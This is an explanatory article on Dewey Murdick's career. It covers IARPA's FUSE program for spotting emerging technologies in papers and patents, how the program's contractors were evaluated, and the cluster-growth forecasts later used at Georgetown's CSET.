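# Dewey Murdick: from IARPA's FUSE program to Georgetown's CSET

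## Who is Dewey Murdick, and how did he get from IARPA to CSET?

Dewey Murdick is a computational physicist who has spent much of his career working on how to spot new technologies early from what scientists and engineers publish, which is far more than anyone can read. In the early 2010s he ran FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), a program in which the US intelligence community paid outside teams to find out whether computers could detect emerging technologies in papers and patents. From 2019 he built the data science team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center that uses related methods and puts its tools online for anyone to use. He then led the center until September 2025.

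Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. For a long time, people normally did this by asking a panel of experts. In *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, IARPA complained that this was slow, that it depended on specialists in one field at a time, and that hardly anyone checked the results systematically against later events. The agency wanted to speed up the scanning with literature mining, which uses software to find patterns in large bodies of text and the records attached to them, such as which papers cite which or how fast a new term spreads.

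Murdick used flash memory as an example of why this might work. He told GovLoop, for *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball*, that researchers theorized about the underlying chips in the 1970s, had a laboratory specimen in 1980 and publicized the technology widely from 1984. A new technology is first mentioned in an obscure journal, then in papers by competing scientists, then in papers by engineers, and finally in marketing. Somebody who knows the field will notice this, but Murdick was thinking of an analyst who has to watch every field at once and has no search term: "Can you find what you need to know without knowing what you're looking for?"

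### Program manager at IARPA

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It dates from 2006, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*. IARPA describes its research as "high-risk, high-payoff", and it does seem to accept the risk. ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* tells program managers to take risks and accept failure, provided they maintain technical integrity and fully document the results.

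An IARPA program manager comes up with a program's concept, sets its goals, writes the test criteria and milestones, and handles the contracts and money, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*. Terms are short, since a typical program lasts three to five years. Universities and companies compete for the contracts and do the research, which the manager judges by criteria fixed in advance. Credit for the FUSE software therefore goes to the teams that wrote it, but the choice of problem and the idea of what would count as solving it were much more Murdick's.

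Murdick earned a bachelor's degree at Andrews University and a doctorate in engineering physics at the University of Virginia, where he simulated how atoms of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor, assemble themselves. According to GovLoop, he had also written payroll and inventory software in COBOL, an old business programming language, and first entered government as a scientific and technical analyst for the Army. He had therefore already done the kind of work FUSE was meant to help with.

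By 17 June 2010 he was presenting the idea to would-be bidders, in slides titled *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (Murdick, 2010). The contracts took another year. ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011), a press release of 27 September, named four lead teams: BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International. In public, Murdick was more cautious at this time than GovLoop's "crystal ball" headline suggested. "We're trying to find out if this is even feasible," he told GovLoop. He also said, "This is really hard," but was "sanguine" that five years would be enough.

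Murdick stopped managing FUSE before it ended in 2017. He was still the program manager in February 2013, according to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*. By August 2015, Jason Matheny had taken over. Matheny was an economist who had joined IARPA in 2009 and become known there for a very large geopolitical forecasting tournament. ODNI (2015) listed FUSE among the programs he had been managing when it announced his promotion to director of IARPA. No public record seems to give the exact date of the handover. A third manager, Robert Rahmer, also led FUSE at some point after he arrived in 2014, according to IARPA's *Robert Rahmer*, which doesn't give the dates. Rahmer most likely took over after Matheny became director.

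Murdick had meanwhile moved up inside IARPA. According to his biographies, he co-founded "an office in anticipatory intelligence", which is almost certainly the Office for Anticipating Surprise. IARPA (2015) invited research proposals for that office on 15 January and listed two contacts, Murdick and Matheny. The topics included pandemics, terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and foreign weapons programs, but the first two on the list were close to FUSE's work. The first was detecting and forecasting "emergent phenomena", such as technical innovation and its adoption, and the second was software that would build and update taxonomies of science automatically. The office mostly wanted small early studies of up to twelve months, which might later grow into full programs.

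IARPA uses "anticipatory intelligence" to mean forecasting that can be marked right or wrong. According to IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence*, which lists FUSE among the past programs, each program must forecast well-defined events and compare the forecasts with what happened. It must also report how early and how accurate the forecasts were, and how many false alarms and misses there were. This is a demanding standard for technology forecasting, and Murdick helped set up the office that applied it.

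### Homeland Security, Chan Zuckerberg and a piece of FUSE

He next worked at the Department of Homeland Security as chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist. According to CSET's biography, he had "a key oversight role" over the department's research and development portfolio. The biographies give no dates, but he must have joined after January 2015, when he was still a contact at IARPA, and he was there by early 2017.

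The evidence for 2017 comes from Meta, a Canadian startup that siblings Sam and Amy Molyneux founded in 2010 to help scientists keep up with the literature. It was not part of Facebook's business, although Facebook's parent company later took over the name. Its software was designed to analyze new papers as they came out and project their impact. In 2017 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, agreed to buy Meta. The announcement by Sam Molyneux, the chief executive, *Meta + The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative*, ends by thanking several advisers, including "Dewey Murdick (US DHS)".

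Meta commercialized machine-learning methods that SRI International, one of the four original FUSE teams, had developed under the program. Molyneux thanked both SRI and IARPA, and described the result as "an AI technology that can read millions of papers" and find emerging discoveries "years ahead of time." He made that claim as a founder on the day of a sale, with no test result to support it. He also did not say how much of the product relied on SRI's work and how much on the neural networks Meta had built itself.

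Murdick then joined the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which had bought Meta, as director of science analytics, leading work on metrics, data science and machine learning. A biography from IDGA says that this work was for "Meta and science-related initiatives", while later versions, such as CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, use the vaguer phrase "scientist-facing products". He had commissioned research from SRI as a government manager, advised the company that turned it into a product, and then worked on that product for its new owner. Meta also brought FUSE technology to a general audience for the first time. FUSE was for intelligence analysts, whereas the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI to Boost Scientific Research with AI-powered Meta* offered free accounts to anybody who joined the queue. The initiative closed Meta in March 2022, when Murdick had been at Georgetown for about three years.

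### CSET and its IARPA roots

CSET started in early 2019 with an unusually large grant for a new think tank. The foundation Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $55 million over five years, in a grant it categorizes under risks from advanced AI. The center is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and provides policymakers with research on how new technologies affect security. It now focuses on AI, advanced computing and biotechnology.

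Matheny, who had run IARPA until shortly before, was CSET's founding director, and Murdick was its founding director of data science. The two had previously set up an office together, and Matheny had inherited Murdick's program. CSET's connection to IARPA was still personal rather than institutional, since CSET is part of a university, publishes its work, and was launched with private money.

CSET also had a different purpose from FUSE. When the center opened, The Washington Post's *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) quoted Matheny as saying that technologists tend to neglect the details of policy and policymakers the details of technology, a gap CSET was meant to fill. When asked what an emerging technology is in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he gave AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as examples, all of them already familiar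 in Washington. FUSE was supposed to find technical areas that nobody had thought to list. A center that starts from a known list needs data, at least at first, to find out who is doing the research, in which countries, and how fast it is growing.

Much of what Murdick's team produced in the first two years fits that description. The team counted AI patents around the world in a September 2020 brief, and in another study used new analytic tools to examine the public AI research of China's security forces. Early in the pandemic, CSET coordinated CORD-19, a collection of scholarly articles on the coronavirus that the White House and several research groups assembled for others to mine. Another project, the crowd-forecasting pilot Foretell, owed more to Matheny's side of IARPA than to FUSE. The projects closest to FUSE were the team's forecasts of which research areas would grow and its Map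 of Science, a public map of the world's research literature.

### Running the center

In March 2021 Matheny left for a post at the White House and Murdick became interim director, according to a news story that CSET reposted. OECD's *Dewey Murdick* shows that he was director by 2022, and he later became executive director.

The new job involved much less data work. According to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*, he now managed about 60 people, the center's operations and its dealings with government and industry. He also became one of the center's public voices. CSET's list of his work is mostly patents, papers and forecasting up to 2021, then shifts to testimony to Congress, including hearings before the Senate intelligence committee and the House science committee, and opinion pieces in *Nature*, *TIME*, *The Hill* and *Fortune*, several of them written with colleagues. The testimony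 and opinion pieces are usually about how to govern AI. A team that reported to him continued to expand the data tools in these years, so it is hard to say how much of any later tool is his own work.

Murdick said in Georgetown University's *Redefining Learning for the AI Age* that he has always tried "to follow the data wherever it leads", even when it goes against received opinion, and that CSET did not pick sides. Most heads of research centers would say something similar, but his successor, Helen Toner, offers some support for his account. She told CSET that the center has no "house view", that its researchers can disagree even on hot-button issues, and that Murdick "modeled" this. Toner is not a neutral source, but having no house view is a concrete practice that outsiders can look for in the center's publications. Nobody calculates a false alarm rate for a policy brief, so this discipline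 is looser than the one at IARPA, where a forecasting program had to report its false alarms.

He left the post in 2025, and Toner took over as interim executive director on 2 September. She had helped found CSET and was its director of strategy and foundational research grants, with a background in chemical engineering and security studies (CSET announcement, 2025). In its newsletter, CSET (2025) said Murdick had led the center for "nearly five years", though counted from March 2021 it was four and a half.

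Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice and senior fellow, working on AI in education. He is helping to set up the university's Academic Innovation Network and leads research on how students and professors can work with AI and still think for themselves. In Georgetown University's *A Q&A with Dewey Murdick, Leader of Georgetown's New AI Learning Incubator*, he worried that students who start with AI's help may end up "dependent on tools they don't understand". For his first year, he planned to return to teaching and ask employers how well prepared graduates are.

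Toner still appears to lead CSET. The executive director's letter in the center's latest annual report (CSET, 2026) begins "When we founded CSET", which fits her but not a newcomer.

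## What was FUSE meant to detect, and how was it judged?

According to slides that Murdick showed to would-be bidders in June 2010, an analyst who wanted to know whether a technology was emerging had to choose the technology first, then search for key phrases and go through the results by hand. This took months for a single technical area. The data were often about 10,000 records of titles, authors and citations, although software could in principle draw on the full text of 10 million documents. Analysts also tended to miss connections between fields.

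Murdick wanted software that would cover all of the scientific and patent literature, update its results every month and nominate areas the analyst had not thought of. By his count, commercial databases held about 55 million publications in English and about 8 million patents in Japanese.

### What counts as emergence

IARPA based the program on the hypothesis that when a technology emerges, it leaves traces in public papers and patents. Murdick proposed, more specifically, that the full text of these documents contains features that reliably identify emergence. His version was easier to disprove. If it was right, software that analyzed how scientists write about a technique should do better than software that only counted papers and citations.

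Murdick defined some terms for the real world and others for the literature. In the real world, a technical capability is the ability to turn knowledge into testable theories and then use them in an algorithm or a physical device. Technical emergence is the process by which people discover or invent such a capability, explore it, adopt it, apply it and spread it. In the literature, a technical area is a set of at least about 100 related documents on one coherent concept, which may change over time. Emergence can appear within a single area or a few similar ones. He called it "co-emergence" when it draws on several dissimilar areas.

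FUSE could measure only the literature. When a company keeps its work secret, little of it appears there, so the hypothesis was bound to hold better for some technologies than for others.

### From documents to a ranked list

Murdick planned the system as a sequence of five steps. One of his examples was the DNA microarray, a device that measures the activity of many genes at once.

The software would begin with "observables", the information it could extract from a single document: the authors and their institutions, the funders, the methods and equipment, and whether a sentence states a goal or a result. For microarrays, the first documents were a patent application from June 1989 and a paper in *Science* from February 1991 on using light to control chemical synthesis, and at that point there was very little to observe.

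The next step was to combine observables from many related documents into features, such as the number of papers that use microarrays as a method, or the network of people who write papers together. Murdick showed the coauthor network for the first 130 microarray papers. Grants are also useful evidence. The company Affymetrix won two from US government agencies in 1992.

The software would then follow each feature over time and reduce its curve to a few landmarks, such as the point where growth speeds up, the maximum or a plateau. For example, the first academic papers on applications of microarrays appeared in 1993, Affymetrix released its GeneChip in 1994, and a standard for sharing microarray data followed in 2002. Murdick wanted a library of such sequences so that the software could look for the same pattern elsewhere.

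Statistical models would turn the landmarks into indicator scores. The scores would indicate whether something new had triggered a development, whether the capability was maturing and having an impact, and whether people were applying it. The software would then rank all technical areas by score in a queue. An analyst could take an area from the top and trace the evidence back to the documents to check the ranking before acting on it.

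Microarrays were Murdick's example of co-emergence. Several fields combined to produce the capability, and papers on it later appeared in oncology, pathology, computer science and statistics, among others. Genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating natural selection, instead came out of one technical area and then spread to many. They also emerged much more slowly. The first articles on evolution-inspired algorithms appeared in the 1950s and 1960s with little follow-up, and the first international conference on genetic algorithms did not take place until 1985, so software that raised an alert at the first paper would have been decades early.

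Both examples benefit from hindsight. Murdick knew which patent application to put at the start of the chart. In 1989 it was one of a great many applications, and the software would have had to pick it out without knowing about the GeneChip.

### The planned phases and targets

Murdick divided the program into phases, each with a target. In the table, "Worth review" stands for his category "High Priority for Review", which he explained as "worth looking at".

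| Phase | Planned length | Task | Target for top-ranked areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Show on case studies that full text supports indicators of emergence | No percentage |
| 2a | 15 months | Find emerging areas among many thousands | Over 60% worth review |
| 2b | 15 months | The same task | Over 80% worth review |
| 3 | 12 months | Find co-emergence across dissimilar areas | Over 70% worth review |

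The phase 3 figure is presumably lower because the task was harder. Murdick also wanted the system to take in 30 days of new publications and patent filings and assess every technical area within 24 hours of computing.

The targets in Murdick's June 2010 slides were plans, and the final contracts may have had different ones. He had warned bidders that the formal solicitation, which IARPA released on 14 September 2010, would override anything he presented in June.

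The percentages depended on expert judgment. Experts would look at the top of each team's queue and decide which areas deserved an analyst's time, using rules published beforehand. An area could therefore count as a success in the queue without ever taking off. IARPA would also check where the software ranked a control group of past cases, some of which had emerged and some of which had not. This evaluation was a reasonable test of a tool that only suggests what to look at, but it didn't test forecasts.

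### What the teams built

The four lead contractors, BAE, Columbia, Raytheon BBN and SRI, worked on the same problem but didn't agree on what emergence is.

SRI's system was called Copernicus. *A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence* (Alexander, 2013) describes emergence as a process in which a community of experts adopts a concept and keeps working on it until it fundamentally changes what people understand or can do. Copernicus therefore tracked changes in the community more than its size. Its indicators included how fast researchers took up the concept, whether a core of important authors and works had formed, whether "camps" had developed around subtopics, and how far the concept had spread to different applications. A Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as evidence comes in, combined the indicators into one emergence score.

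Alexander showed how well one sample indicator separated known cases. Of the concepts that had not emerged, 46% scored 2.2 or lower, compared with 15% of those that had. The indicator was useful but weak, because discarding everything at or below 2.2 would keep 85% of the emerging concepts but also 54% of the others. SRI therefore needed to combine several indicators.

The user also had to give Copernicus a concept, and the software then estimated whether that concept was emerging at a given time. That suited the phase 1 case studies, but it is much easier than Murdick's original problem, in which the analyst has no search term. Porter, Garner and colleagues, who had taken part in FUSE, write in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players* that Meta later implemented SRI's Copernicus system.

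BAE's system, ARBITER, used a theory from sociology in which people, institutions, funders, documents and technical terms all belong to one network. In *ARBITER*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues (2013) defined emergence as growth in this network's robustness, meaning its ability to keep functioning when it loses important members. A mature field is also robust, but its robustness hardly changes. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, one of BAE's several partners, worked mainly on explaining the system's conclusions clearly enough for analysts to act on them. Its *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers That Help Search Out the New Technologies* (2012) put Rensselaer's share of the funding at $510,000 for the initial phase.

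Babko-Malaya and colleagues also described the phase 1 test. Experts considered eight technologies, including DNA microarrays, genetic algorithms and cold fusion, in six five-year periods between 1981 and 2010. For each technology in each period, they answered whether a community of practice existed, whether anyone had demonstrated a practical application, and whether scientists were debating the concept. Cold fusion, the claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature that other laboratories failed to reproduce, was a good case to include because a burst of papers and debate can look a lot like emergence. But the test had at most 144 answers, which isn't many for choosing among dozens of possible indicators.

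In phase 2, BAE's team began forecasting "prominence", which for a technical term meant a significant increase in its use three years later. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, reported precision, the share of forecasts that came true, and recall, the share of actual events that the system forecast. For English patents, average recall was 0.49 and precision was apparently 0.52 (the paper omits the word "precision" there). For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision 0.61. ARBITER therefore forecast about half of the terms that took off, and somewhat more than half of its forecasts were right. Precision was higher for Chinese patents, most likely because more of the Chinese terms took off.

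Most of the predictive power came from the trend in a term's past use. If more and more patents used a term, its use was likely to rise further. The rank correlation between this trend and later growth was 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. After the team allowed for past use, the most helpful indicator was how often authors described the technology as useful or in use, with a correlation of 0.20. The inventors' standing, measured by their citation record, added almost nothing.

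BAE's examples also show what a momentum forecast can miss. Using data up to 2007, ARBITER gave "RFID antenna" the highest score of ten computing terms and "quantum computing" a score of zero, a forecast that its use would stay flat or fall until 2010. The team was not surprised, since the term had rarely appeared in patents, and the forecast may even have been correct for those three years. But an intelligence analyst would want to hear about a technology like quantum computing early, and the term ranked first of the ten on another ARBITER indicator, the number of inventors who described it as an invention.

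Porter and colleagues took four criteria for emergence from FUSE: novelty, persistence, growth and community. They conceded that both they and FUSE were "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence of ideas."

### Did the full text help?

Columbia's team directly tested Murdick's more specific hypothesis. *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) used 3.8 million full-text articles and 48 million metadata records to forecast the growth of 5,923 scientific terms. The team's software labeled each sentence by its purpose. A new idea should appear first where authors state their aims, then in comparisons with rival ideas, and finally in background sections, once researchers take it for granted.

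In a forecast for 2007 using data up to 2003, the rank correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.34 with metadata alone, 0.41 with text features alone and 0.43 with both. The text features did better than metadata even though the team had full text for only a small part of the collection. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although a correlation of 0.43 still leaves many terms in the wrong order. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) found that new combinations of technologies leave an early trace in the language of patents, sometimes decades in advance. The idea behind FUSE has therefore held up fairly well, but these results don't show that it can produce dependable alerts.

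### Why success was hard to measure

Looking back, Murdick thought the main difficulty had been finding a robust and defensible way to define and measure performance. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes several methods the program tried. At one stage the teams ranked groups of documents by how strongly they were emerging, and evaluators compared the ranking with expert opinion. At another they ranked technical terms within a defined area, and evaluators checked the ranking against how often authors used the terms later. The program also tried several formulas for precision, recall and false alarms, as well as rank correlations and percentage errors. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, which makes it hard to tell whether the software improved.

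Small counts were one of the technical problems. A topic that goes from five papers to seven has grown by 40%, but two papers may mean nothing. The growth measure that FUSE gave to Columbia's team shows one way to deal with this. It compares r, a weighted average of how many documents used a term before the forecast, with f, the same average for the later period:

growth score = (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

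The score is zero if f is smaller than r or smaller than 1. The first factor rises with relative growth, and the second lowers the score when counts are small. A term that doubles from 1 document to 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a term that doubles from 50 to 100 scores 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. The counts came only from *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so a technology could spread through engineering journals and still score zero.

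Another problem was that the evaluators had to decide how much growth counts as emergence, and any threshold is partly arbitrary. If the threshold is 8% a year, a forecast that an area will emerge counts as wrong even if the area grows by 7.9%.

Leakage of future information is harder to notice. To test a forecasting method without waiting several years, researchers pretend that it is, say, 2012, make a forecast and compare it with what happened by 2015. This only works if all the data were available in 2012, and usually some were not. Scopus, the publication database that Klavans and colleagues used, keeps adding older papers. It had about 2.17 million papers from 2012 when they first built their model, and later updates added about 11% more. Software that groups papers by citation can also use citations made after the forecast date. A method tested on such data will look better than it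 would have been at the time.

Columbia's test seems to have had some leakage too. The list of terms came from papers published up to 2007, the last year of the forecasts. McKeown and colleagues also trained their model on some terms and tested it on others over the same years, but an analyst in 2003 couldn't have trained a model on results from 2007. The comparison between text and metadata is probably still fair, because both had the same advantage, but the correlations may be too high.

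### The weather-forecast standard

Users also had to understand the score, and a rank correlation of 0.43 means little to somebody deciding whether to spend a week on an alert. After consulting potential users, the people involved chose to compare it with storm forecasts. According to Klavans and colleagues, the best predictions of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms that occur. People still board up their windows on such a forecast, because acting on a false alarm does less harm than ignoring a real storm.

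The Critical Success Index (CSI) combines precision and recall. It divides the number of correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and missed events. Suppose that 100 research areas take off and a system makes 150 forecasts, of which 50 are right. The other 100 forecasts are false alarms, and the system misses 50 areas, so the CSI is 50/(50 + 100 + 50) = 25%. Precision is 50/150, or 33%, and recall is 50/100, or 50%. The formula 1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1 links the three measures, and here it gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

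The index leaves out areas where the system correctly predicted no growth. This is sensible when events are rare. If 100 areas out of 10,000 grow, a system that never predicts growth is right 99% of the time, but its CSI is zero.

The 25% threshold is not directly comparable to the 80% in Murdick's slides, because the two figures measure different things. An expert can find an area worth examining even if it never grows, whereas the CSI counts only growth that happened. The weakness of the new standard is that it comes from meteorology. We can't infer from three-day storm forecasts how predictable research should be over three years, or how many false alarms an intelligence agency can tolerate. The threshold is best understood as a level of reliability that people already accept in storm forecasts.

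ARBITER's published figures would correspond to a CSI of about 34% for English patents and 36% for Chinese ones. These figures don't show that BAE passed the test, because the team had tuned its threshold to get good precision and recall, and forecasting is easier when many terms are rising. Klavans and colleagues attributed the 25% threshold to FUSE and later tested their own forecasts against it.

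### What is known about the final results

IARPA does not seem to have published a final evaluation of FUSE. The agency's later program page shows that it had narrowed the program's goals from groups of documents in English and at least two other languages to technical terms in English and Chinese. The page has no performance figures. Klavans and colleagues wrote of "multiple pragmatic and research advances" but gave no final scores either.

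The public evidence therefore consists mostly of what the teams published about their own systems. It supports the claim that text improves forecasts of which terms will become more common. There seems to be no public evidence on whether any team reached the targets of 60% to 80%, whether the software could process the world's literature within 24 hours, or whether it ever alerted an analyst to an important technology that nobody was watching. It is also unclear what happened to BAE's contract. IARPA's later page lists only Columbia, Raytheon BBN and SRI as the lead contractors.

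## How did CSET's growth forecasts come out of FUSE, and how accurate are they?

FUSE is connected to CSET's forecasts through Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack of SciTech Strategies, a company that maps science by analyzing which papers cite which. SciTech was not one of FUSE's four lead teams, but the program paid for some of its research. *Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (Small, Boyack and Klavans, 2013) acknowledges IARPA support under a contract number that Klavans and colleagues later listed among FUSE's. SciTech was most likely a subcontractor to one of the lead teams. Murdick was still managing FUSE in early 2013, so he probably knew the company's work years before CSET became its client.

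### The 71 emerging topics

Small and colleagues wanted to find emerging topics in the whole scientific literature without starting from a list, which was also Murdick's original problem. They made two maps of the same 18 million documents. One map grouped papers that cite each other directly. Most of its 84,000 or so clusters lasted for all 15 years of data, so a new cluster was a strong sign of something new. The other map grouped papers that later authors cite together. SciTech redrew it every year, and its groups formed and disappeared quickly. A topic ranked high if many of its papers on the direct-citation map also belonged to newly formed groups on the other map.

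SciTech selected the top 25 topics for each year from 2007 to 2010, a total of 71 after removing repeats. Iron-based superconductors ranked first, and the list also included swine flu, graphene nanosheets and cloud computing. The safety of terpene alcohols as fragrance ingredients made the list too, apparently because of a single journal issue. On average, the method identified a topic as emerging 2.3 years after its most cited paper or after an outside event such as a drug safety alert, so it detected topics already under way rather than forecasting them.

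There is no accepted list of emerging topics to check SciTech's list against, so SciTech looked at prizes. Of 11 winners of the Breakthrough Prize in life sciences, five had worked in a top-25 topic, compared with four of 51 winners of the older Lasker Award. Small and colleagues conceded that their tests gave no conclusive or statistically significant evidence that the method worked, and they had not looked for topics it missed. In *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, Han and Magee (2017) compared SciTech's topics with emerging groups of patents from the same years and found only a weak connection.

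### What the 2020 model predicts

The 2020 paper by Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, who was by then at CSET, avoided this problem by forecasting an outcome that anyone with the data can count, namely which research clusters would see extreme growth over the next three years. The method kept SciTech's direct-citation map and dropped the other one. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the center's data tools, states in its *Research Cluster Dataset* that Murdick and SciTech "helped develop the clustering concept and methodology."

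Klavans and colleagues built two models from the Scopus database. The 2012 model, which used data up to that year, had 91,726 clusters, and the 2018 model had 104,677. They took the idea of a cluster from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who saw research communities as groups that work on a shared problem and can be identified by their citations. New communities are fairly rare on this view. For example, when researchers found a scalable way to make graphene in 2004, people already working on carbon nanotubes and related materials moved over to it. This is a reason to expect that the recent history of existing clusters will help predict their future.

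The paper measured growth in a cluster's share of all publications, so that a cluster would not seem to grow just because the database did:

annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1/years between them) − 1

The target year is three years after the forecast, and the peak year is the year with the highest share up to the forecast. A cluster at its peak when the forecast is made has to increase its share by 26% in three years to reach 8% a year. One that peaked three years earlier has to end up 59% above its old peak, because the 8% applies to all six years since that peak. The 8% figure comes from business portfolio analysis, which often uses 10% revenue growth to separate markets. The number of publications rises by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share is about 10% growth in papers.

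Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four:

- Stage is 1/(years since the peak + 1). A cluster at its peak gets 1, and one that peaked a year ago gets 0.5.
- Paper vitality shows how recent the cluster's papers from the last ten years are. It is the average of 1/(age + 1), so it would be 1 if they all came out in the forecast year and 1/11 if they were all ten years old.
- Change in reference vitality shows whether authors have started citing newer work. Reference vitality is a similar average for the works that the cluster's newest papers cite, and the indicator compares it with the cluster's own ten-year average.
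- Papers in top journals is the number of papers that year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores, on a logarithmic scale.

They standardized each indicator, which means that 0 stands for the average cluster that year and 1 for one standard deviation above it. A regression for yes-or-no outcomes then supplied the weights:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × papers in top journals

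Two computing clusters from the ten with the highest scores in 2014 show how this works:

| | Weight | Software-defined networks | Cellular network energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 0.292 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Paper vitality | 0.473 | 5.03 | 4.13 |
| Change in reference vitality | 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Papers in top journals | 0.113 | 3.12 | 2.32 |
| Score | | 3.80 | 3.25 |
| Actual growth a year, 2014–2017 | | 45.9% | −1.0% |

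For software-defined networks, the sum is 1.01 + 2.38 + 0.05 + 0.35, or 3.80 after rounding. The cluster's share of world publications roughly tripled by 2017. The cluster on cellular network energy efficiency was also at its peak in 2014 and full of recent papers, but then shrank slightly. Eight of the top ten computing clusters had extreme growth. The fastest, the internet of things, grew by 54.8% a year although it had the lowest score of the ten. The score ranks clusters by how likely they are to pass 8% growth and isn't meant to predict how fast they will grow.

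The formula mostly measures momentum. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those at their peak went on to extreme growth, compared with 7% of those one year past it and 0.6% of those three years past it. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since a cluster that has lost share must first regain it.

### The 2020 results

FUSE's threshold was a Critical Success Index (CSI) of 25%, the level of a good three-day storm forecast. Klavans and colleagues made 1.5 forecasts for every cluster that actually saw extreme growth, so to pass, a model had to find at least half of these clusters, which meant that at least a third of its forecasts were right. A real forecaster wouldn't know the number of extreme-growth clusters in advance, but knowing it probably didn't help the model much, because the number was fairly stable from year to year.

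For 2014, each model met the threshold in six of nine fields, and both met it in biochemistry, computing, applied physics, medicine and engineering. In computing, the 2012 model found 64.5% of the clusters with extreme growth, and 42.9% of its forecasts were right. In civics, which includes economics, law and political science, the figures were only 29.7% and 19.7%. Klavans and colleagues suggested that popular media might give earlier signals in civics. The 2012 model met the threshold in basic physics by finding five of the ten clusters with extreme growth, and would have missed it with one fewer. The 2018 model didn't meet the threshold in that field.

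Across the fields, about 530 of the 2012 model's 1,500 forecasts were correct, and its CSI was about 27%. Only about 4% of the clusters had extreme growth, so the model was about nine times as precise as picking at random. A better comparison is with a simple rule, such as forecasting extreme growth for every cluster at its peak. By the paper's counts for 2013, that rule would have had a CSI of about 17%. The model did better, but a good part of its success came from information about which clusters were at their peak.

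All these results leave out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, about two-thirds of the total. With all clusters included, neither model reached 25% in any year. Klavans and colleagues excluded the small clusters because users said they cared little about them, and because tiny clusters can pass 8% by chance. But new technologies usually start with few papers, and FUSE was meant to detect them early. The 25% threshold was met only for research that had already attracted some attention.

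### How fair was the test?

The weights came from the 2012 model's forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so its test for 2014 reused data that had set them. This flaw is less serious than it would normally be because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, and because the regression gave broadly similar weights in other years. The choice of indicators is a slightly bigger worry. By the paper's own account, hindsight influenced it, because the indicators had "worked" in the 2012 model.

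The 2018 model's test for 2014 had the opposite problem. Its weights came from the other model, but later citations had influenced its clusters. Klavans and colleagues estimated that such citations move less than 1% of papers to another cluster each year. They thought this was not too severe, but had not measured its effect on the CSI.

The test closest to a real forecast is the 2012 model's forecast for 2012, because its clusters used no later citations and its weights came from other forecast years. Even with small clusters excluded, the model missed the threshold for 2012, as it did for 2010 and 2011. The paper calls the dip "perplexing" and offers two possible causes: the way SciTech added new papers to the old clusters, or flaws in the older clustering software. Either could be right, but the claim that the method met FUSE's standard still depends on tests that were easier than a real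 forecast.

The measured growth also depended on how the software formed the clusters. Software-defined networks grew by 45.9% a year in the 2012 model and 24.7% in the 2018 model, and direct communication between devices grew by 27.8% and 14.0%. Both topics exceed 8% in both models, but a topic closer to 8% could count as a success in one and a failure in the other. The 2018 model also gave high scores to some clusters without a clear theme. One of these, for which the paper had no more specific label than "general computing", then shrank by 77% a year.

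Klavans and colleagues called the study "a starting point". They thought its biggest flaw might be the indicators, which include nothing about why researchers leave a field or stop entering it. A model like this will tend to miss when a popular topic peaks, as it did with cellular energy efficiency. They also warned that past predictability does not guarantee future predictability, and that Scopus might cover Chinese-language research poorly.

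### CSET's version in 2021

CSET then applied the method to a much larger collection that included Chinese research. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) combined 382.8 million records from four databases: Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure. The team included Murdick and, under a paid CSET contract, Boyack and Klavans. They treated two records as the same document if at least three of six details matched, such as the title, year and authors, and then used looser text matching to catch more duplicates. This left 237.6 million documents, more than half of which were excluded because they had no usable citation links.

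The team used only citations, not the papers' text, to draw the clusters. It started with about 55 million papers that had both cited others and been cited. The Leiden algorithm grouped them so that papers cited others in their own cluster much more than chance would predict. The team aimed for clusters of several hundred papers, broke up those with fewer than 50, and assigned the leftover papers to the clusters they had the most citation links with. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers.

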